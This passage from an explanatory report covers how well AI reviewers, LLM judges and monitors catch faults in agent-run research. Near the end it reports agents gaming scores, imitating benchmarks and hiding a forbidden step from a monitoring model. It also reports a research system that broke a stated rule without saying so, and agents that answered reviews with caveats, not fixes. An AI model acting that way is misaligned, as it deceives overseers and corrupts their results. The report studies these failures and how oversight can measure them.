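Here m is the share that each reviewer misses, and r is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they coincide.

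| Correlation between misses | Faults that both reviewers miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4% |
| 0.2 | 7.2% |
| 0.4 | 10.4% |
| 0.8 | 16.8% |
| 1 | 20% |

Tests of LLM judges suggest that the correlation can be substantial. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges labelled 1,000 items, and the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. With that correlation, a second reviewer would cut the missed faults from 20% to about 10%. The paper converts the correlation into an equivalent number of independent judges:

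n / (1 + (n − 1) × r) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2

All nine judges were wrong on the same 51 items. If their errors were independent, the expected number of such items would be less than one. But the correlation between two judges' errors ranged from 0.16 to 0.60 depending on the pair, so the choice of the second judge matters.

Models also tend to make the same specific mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so the 60% doesn't prove that the models share a hidden flaw. Whatever the cause, a model reviewing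 another's work may miss an error because it would have made the same one.

These studies measured errors in labels and answers, not faults missed in research. Some apparent errors may come from wrong or disputed human labels, which would make several judges look wrong at once. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) lists disagreement between human raters as one possible cause of the correlated errors it found.

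The closest evidence on research papers is more encouraging. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30, but together they caught 93. The seven errors they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. He did not measure false alarms, which also add up when a team combines several reviewers.

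### Choosing a more independent second reviewer

The easiest option is to use a reviewer model from another company, but this may not help much. In the comparison by Kim and colleagues, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only about 2 percentage points more often than models from different companies, after adjusting for accuracy. On a second set of questions, the difference was about 7 points. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of three companies' models, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. It puts the usual figure for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. Still, some pairs of models are much more independent than others. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), a measure of how often two models give the same wrong answer ranged from 0.02 to 0.47 across four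 example pairs.

Giving the second reviewer different evidence seems to help more than changing the model. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), judges that didn't receive the source document had a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of at most 0.59, where guessing gives 0.5. Judges that received it scored at least 0.78. In another test, Claude Opus had an F1 of 0.22 without the document, while Gemini had 0.34 with it. A team that can afford two reviews should therefore give the second reviewer files or logs that the first didn't see, instead of only changing the model.

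Running the code provides evidence that doesn't depend on how a model reads the code. A reviewer that reads the maths scorer may also assume that every answer contains a number, but if it runs the scorer on a file of blank answers, it will get a score of 100%. The reviewer still has to think of this test and recognise that the score is wrong.

Reading the files without rerunning the code may catch most mismatches. Of the 1,479 fabricated claims that FabScore found, only about 21 were mainly cases where a rerun gave a different number. Most conflicted with the code or stored logs. But some experiments took too long to rerun, so the count of 21 understates what rerunning could reveal.

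A second reviewer also helps little if nobody acts on its findings. The agents that Kirgis's team studied responded to AI reviews by adding caveats to their papers, so a person should decide which criticisms require a new experiment.

### Testing a reviewer with planted faults

A team can measure its reviewer's sensitivity by planting faults in finished projects and counting how many the reviewer finds. The team should start with projects that people have already checked, and keep a clean copy of each to measure false alarms.

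The type of planted fault determines what the test measures. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) changes a speed-up from 2.25 to 2.5 times in one part of a paper and leaves the correct figure elsewhere. A reviewer can find that contradiction by reading carefully, so the test shows how well it reads the text. To test whether a reviewer can find faults in the experiment, the team has to plant some in the code. For example, the team could make the script fall back to the old prompt, or make the scorer count blank answers as correct, then rerun the experiment so that the logs and the paper match the altered code. Luo's team did something similar by adding the test data to the training set and changing the logs to match.

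Each copy should contain only a few planted faults, as most real projects probably have only a few. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) makes three faulty copies of every paper, each with one general, one mathematical, one numerical and one citation error. Across the three copies, each type of error appears once at each of three levels of severity. Someone should also confirm that the planted faults really are faults. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) planted errors in 74 papers, and the researchers checked a sample of 40 by hand.

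The reviewer then examines all the copies without knowing which are clean. If it flags something in a clean copy, a person has to check whether it is a false alarm or a real fault that everyone had missed. *To Err Is Human* (2025) estimates sensitivity from 90 planted mistakes and precision from human checks of 316 issues flagged in published papers.

Suppose the team plants 40 faults and the reviewer finds 32, for a measured sensitivity of 80% with a 95% interval of about 65% to 90%. The team can give the same copies to a second reviewer to see whether it misses the same faults. If the second reviewer also misses eight and the misses are independent, the two should have about two misses in common. If they have six in common, the correlation between their misses is about 0.7, and the second reviewer adds little.

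Nobody knows how many faults in real papers both reviewers missed, so *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) measures overlap from the defects that reviewers do catch. Planting faults lets researchers count the misses, and can also show which evidence a reviewer needs. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) varies the research record given to the same reviewer and measures how well the reviewer identifies claims that the researchers have corrupted.

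A reviewer that scores well on planted faults may not catch real ones as often, since real faults may be subtler or of a different kind. Litvak notes that nobody knows how his 100 errors compare with those in real papers. The team can make its test more realistic by adding every real fault that the reviewer misses. It should also repeat the test whenever it changes the reviewer's model or prompt.

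## What unchecked output does to the credibility of research

When nobody runs checks like these, faulty results reach readers alongside sound ones. The proportion of published findings that are wrong then depends on the share of tested ideas that are true, how often an experiment detects a true idea, and how often it gives a positive result for a false one.

Suppose researchers test 1,000 ideas, of which 100 are true. Their experiments detect 80% of the true ideas, which gives 80 correct findings. They also give a positive result for 5% of the 900 false ideas, which adds 45 false findings. Of the 125 positive findings, 64% are true. In general:

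share of positive findings that are true = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

Here π is the share of ideas that are true, d is the detection rate and f is the false-positive rate. This is the same calculation as a judge's precision, with experiments in place of labels.

If unnoticed faults in the labels and code raise the false-positive rate to 15%, there are 135 false findings and only 37% of the positive findings are true. Chance alone makes 5% of the experiments on false ideas come out positive, so the rate reaches 15% if faults produce a positive result in only about one in nine of the rest.

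| True ideas | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Positive findings that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 5% | 64% |
| 10% | 80% | 15% | 37% |
| 10% | 60% | 15% | 31% |
| 50% | 80% | 15% | 84% |
| 2% | 80% | 15% | 10% |

Cheap experiments let researchers test more ideas. With the faults, testing 10,000 ideas of the same quality would produce 800 true findings and 1,350 false ones, which is 10 times as many true findings as in the first example but 30 times as many false ones. Researchers also tend to test their most promising ideas first, so the extra 9,000 ideas may be worse. If only 2% of them were true, the total would be 224 true findings and 1,458 false ones, and only 13% of the positive findings would be true.

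When experiments are easier to run, results are also easier to repeat, but repeating them helps more if researchers write new code. Suppose they repeat the 215 positive findings from the faulty experiments on new data. If they write new code, with its own independent faults, 64 true findings and about 20 false ones replicate, so 76% of the replicated findings are true. If they rerun the old code, the 90 findings caused by faults replicate every time, and only 41% of the replicated findings are true.

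Human researchers' work often fails to replicate too. In 2025 Angermeir and colleagues tried to replicate 18 published studies that used language models and fully reproduced none of the ones they could run. A failed replication doesn't prove that the original finding was false, but it does mean that published research already has faults that agents didn't introduce.

### Checking only the disappointing results

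Researchers often look for a bug when a result disappoints them, but are more likely to put a pleasing result straight into the paper. This habit can do a lot of harm even if they find every bug they look for, because bugs that produce pleasing results are more likely to be missed.

Suppose that 20% of the experiments on the same 1,000 ideas contain a fault. Half of the faults make the result positive and half make it negative, whatever the truth. The table shows what happens if researchers check some of the results, find every fault in them and rerun the faulty experiments correctly.

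| Results checked | True findings | False findings | Positive findings that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 126 | 37% |
| Negative results only | 82 | 131 | 39% |
| Positive results only | 72 | 41 | 64% |
| All | 80 | 45 | 64% |

Checking the 200 positive results removes about two thirds of the false findings. Checking the 800 negative results takes four times as much work and recovers eight true findings, but leaves the false ones in place. A team with little time should therefore check its positive results.

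In the essay *Science at LLM Speed* (2026), a systems researcher describes having language models run a research project on recordings of the band Goose with little human approval. One product was a detector for passages where the band leaves a song's written structure and improvises. The researcher described it on a web page and showed it to two friends, but it failed on 44 recordings that had not been used to develop it. It had mistaken changes within the written songs for improvisation.

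The author took the page down and restarted with stricter rules, including a warning against dividing the music into fixed 90-second sections. The new code divided it that way anyway, and the system never reported the contradiction. By the time the author abandoned this second attempt, two draft posts were online and friends had received listening assignments based on the analysis. One person's project can't show how common this is, but the author has a PhD and knew both methodological rules that the system broke.

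False findings also spread to later work. If a conclusion depends on three separate findings, each with a 64% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is 26%. At 37% each, it is 5%. An autonomous system may build on its own findings within hours, before anyone has seen the first one.

### What a peer reviewer can check

Peer reviewers usually judge a paper from its text. The AI reviewer in the study by Luo's team did little better than guessing when it lacked the logs and code, and human reviewers can't see a missing prompt or a faulty scorer in a manuscript either.

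Even with the files, checking a paper costs far more than producing one. The agents in ResearchArena wrote a paper for about \$9. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), human researchers received \$150 an hour, while an agent cost about \$4 an hour in model calls. At the human rate, \$9 pays for less than four minutes of an expert's time. In the study by Brodeur and colleagues, teams of about three people had seven hours to check one article, which would cost about \$3,000 at the same rate, and they still missed most of the known errors.

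Reviewers can save time by using language models themselves. *Science at LLM Speed* cites a 2024 study of four machine-learning conferences, which estimated that models had written or substantially altered 6.5% to 16.9% of the text in reviews. Models can also improve reviews. In a randomised trial at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), some reviewers received a model's suggestions about vague or unprofessional comments. Evaluators who didn't know which reviews had received help found the revised ones more informative.

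Conferences and journals could shift some of the burden of checking back to authors by asking for more evidence. If authors disclose only that an agent wrote the code, a reviewer still can't tell whether the code works. *Autonomous Research Agents* proposes a checklist of things a reviewer can inspect, including random seeds, execution traces, the points where people intervened, and the rule for choosing which results to report.

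Few research systems would pass such a checklist today. Only 38% of the 24 systems in the survey have a reported method for checking that their ideas are new. Nine run a closed loop, in which results feed into the next round of work. Only one of those nine had outside validation within the loop, and it predates language-model agents. These counts are approximate because the survey's two coders agreed less often on autonomy and novelty than on whether a system had released its code.

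### Invented references at ICLR

A reference to a paper that doesn't exist is one of the easiest faults for an outsider to prove, because the proof requires no code or data. ICLR's organisers found such references in papers submitted to the 2026 conference, according to *Science at LLM Speed*. They built a system to screen the bibliographies, sent the references it flagged to senior reviewers, and had the conference leaders check them again. They rejected every paper with a confirmed case before it went through normal peer review.

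At least three people looked at each confirmed case, because the screening system also flagged real references, such as ones with translated titles. A conference that relied on the software alone could reject papers by many innocent authors. If it received 10,000 papers with 40 real references each, a detector with 99.9% specificity would still flag 400 references.

Models can invent references, though an invented reference doesn't prove that a model wrote it, since people also copy and garble references. *Science at LLM Speed* cites a 2023 experiment in which researchers asked two models for short literature reviews on 42 topics and checked the 636 citations. They couldn't verify the existence of 55% of the works cited by GPT-3.5 and 18% of those cited by GPT-4. Both models are now old, and an agent that can search for papers should invent fewer.

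If agents stop inventing references, a clean bibliography will be even weaker evidence that the rest of the paper is sound. A real reference may not support the sentence that cites it, and a paper with perfect references may still report an experiment that never ran. ICLR's check works because anyone can look for a cited paper, but there is often no public record that would expose a wrong number in a results table.

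### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Model-made labels also affect debates outside research. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents this figure and others as information the public needs while the world considers slowing AI development.

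The 26% comes from a prototype called the R&D Automation Index. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic built it by examining Slack messages and other internal work records. The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where no human is involved. At AL3, AI can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or AL4, and none was at AL5.

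Anthropic's own models made the ratings, so the 26% is an LLM judge's rate, uncorrected for its errors, and its accuracy depends heavily on how well the judge separates AL3 from AL4. Suppose 90% of the work is at one of these two levels. If the judge correctly rates 90% of the AL4 work but also rates 20% of the AL3 work as AL4, a reported 26% means a true share of only about 11%. If it never rates AL3 work as AL4 but misses a fifth of the AL4 work, the true share is about 33%.

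The rise in the share of work rated AL4 is more certain than the share itself. The judge gave less than 1% of the work that rating in February, so it can't have wrongly rated much of it as AL4 then. But if most of February's work was far below AL4 and most of August's was close to it, the judge may have made many more false positives in August.

Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges there is no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is a risk. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reports that Anthropic also believes other companies could apply the method to their own data with outside validation.

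An outside check of the rise could be fairly small. Evaluators would draw 200 random work records from each month, remove the dates and Claude's ratings, and have people rate them independently. If each record counted equally, a share of 26% would have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish it easily from 1%. The evaluators would also have to find out how much work leaves no written record and how the index weights large and small tasks. For some records, they should also read the agent's transcript, because a Slack message saying that Claude did most of a task is only somebody's report.

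Such a check requires access that only Anthropic can give. The company plans to bring in independent evaluators from several organisations to monitor measurements like this one, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. METR has already had extensive access to non-public data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative because, it said, the evidence could help other developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have a second opinion on Anthropic's progress but can't check most of the reasons for it.

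The second opinion still has some value, because METR has disagreed with Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) judged that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. The report had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

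According to Anthropic figures reported by Mint, an automated monitor flags about 100,000 agent transcripts a week for further automated review, and people receive about 50 of the most serious. Business Today puts the flagged share at one to two per thousand, which implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, so people see at most about one in a million. To measure what the monitor misses, they would also have to read a random sample of the transcripts it did not flag.

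### Whether people still have to read the code

Reading everything is no longer practical at this scale. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck inside Anthropic. This is an example of Amdahl's law, under which speeding up one part of a process helps only until the other parts take up most of the time. If writing code takes 70% of a project and reviewing it takes 30%, writing ten times faster makes the whole project only 2.7 times faster, and even instant writing would make it only 3.3 times faster.

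Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, thinks better automatic checks can take over much of code review. He describes the stages a team passes through as it automates its programming. In the later stages, people stop asking whether somebody has read the code. When something goes wrong, they ask what information the model was missing and how to supply it next time. This requires giving the model ways to test its work from start to finish. Cherny also recommends automated review and sandboxing (running code where it can do little damage) at every stage, and warns teams not to move to the next stage until they have reason to trust their checks.

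Good evidence supports his position. People get tired and miss errors, whereas an automatic check runs after every change. In the STAR rewrite, such checks exposed wrong comparison signs that a reader could easily have overlooked. A team can also reuse each new check on every later project.

The opposing argument begins with what automatic checks can't detect. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes crisp tasks, where experts can reliably agree on whether an answer is correct, from fuzzy ones, where they can't. Much research on alignment (making AI systems behave as intended) is fuzzy, because nobody can safely release a dangerous model to see what it does. Researchers have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests, and judge how much the results show about how a model would behave if released.

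In most fields, later experiments or practical failures eventually expose mistakes. Bowkis's team, at Britain's AI Security Institute, argues that safety research lacks this protection, because an overly optimistic safety assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the error. The team also expects agents' errors to be harder to spot than human ones, because training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Agents also make mistakes a person probably wouldn't, such as naming a file `scheming_test.py` where the model under test can see it.

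Bowkis and colleagues list writing experiment code as an example of a crisp task, but they add that tasks that look crisp contain many judgement calls. They don't say that people must read the code, but those judgement calls are the reason to read it. An experiment usually has no automatic checker to settle whether its code is right, as a programming competition does, and no written plan covers every missing value, unbalanced dataset or failed call. An agent that corrects its code until the checks pass removes only the errors that the checks can detect. A person who understands the code can notice that it does something nobody thought to test for, and experienced programmers already know how to do this.

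This argument is strongest for results that nothing else will test. If a faulty scorer makes a new training method look useful, engineers may find out when the method fails to improve their next model, but if it makes a model look honest, the model's users may be the first to find out. The argument is not evidence that people read code well enough to catch such faults or could keep up with the volume, and a team that accepts it still has to choose which code to read first.

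### Automated researchers with measurable goals

The study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, two of whom work at Anthropic, shows how much automatic checks can do when researchers can measure the outcome. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train small models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery. For each kind, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each one for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and shared their results.

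Every attempt received a score on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

closed fraction = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

They combined these fractions using the geometric mean, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. A method that closes half the gap on two benchmarks and none on the third has an ordinary average of 0.33 but a geometric mean of zero, so an agent can't succeed by improving only the easiest benchmark.

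Several of the safeguards do work that a human reader would otherwise do. Before training, each agent had to write a short paper describing its method, which it couldn't change after seeing the result. One AI monitor read the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as using benchmark data, and another compared the code with the description. A separate program then scored the trained model, and the agents never saw the test questions. For each behaviour, the researchers also kept back one benchmark that the agents didn't know about.

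The highest-scoring method beat the untrained model on this hidden benchmark for all ten behaviours. The agents tried about 150 methods per behaviour, so the top score could be partly luck, and the hidden benchmark is a check against that. If all the methods were equally good and random error had a standard deviation of 3 points, the best score would be about 8 points too high on average. In a separate test, another system held conversations designed to provoke the bad behaviour, and the results also improved in almost every case.

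Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method for one of seven behaviours. After an average of 6.4 hours, the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Chen and colleagues don't consider this a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas. On three of the seven, no human idea both scored above zero and preserved the model's general abilities, so the agents had little to beat.

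The monitoring found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs (about 38), and the team excluded those runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. Others wrote training data that imitated the benchmark, or hid a forbidden step from the monitor. The 2.4% doesn't include any cheating that the monitoring missed. The monitor that approved the code was also Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have shared some of the agents' blind spots.

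This is good evidence for Cherny's side on problems that researchers can already measure well. People still chose and validated the benchmarks, and that choice mattered because when agents optimised one benchmark instead of several, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests.

Bowkis and colleagues describe a harder problem that the results don't settle, which is how to decide from many such studies whether a model is safe. They give the example of ten papers supporting the same reassuring conclusion. If each paper had an independent 20% chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten were wrong would be about one in ten million. But if all ten used the same scoring code, and there was a 5% chance that it contained a serious fault, the chance that all ten were wrong would be at least 5%. Adding another hundred papers that used the same code would not bring that chance below 5%.
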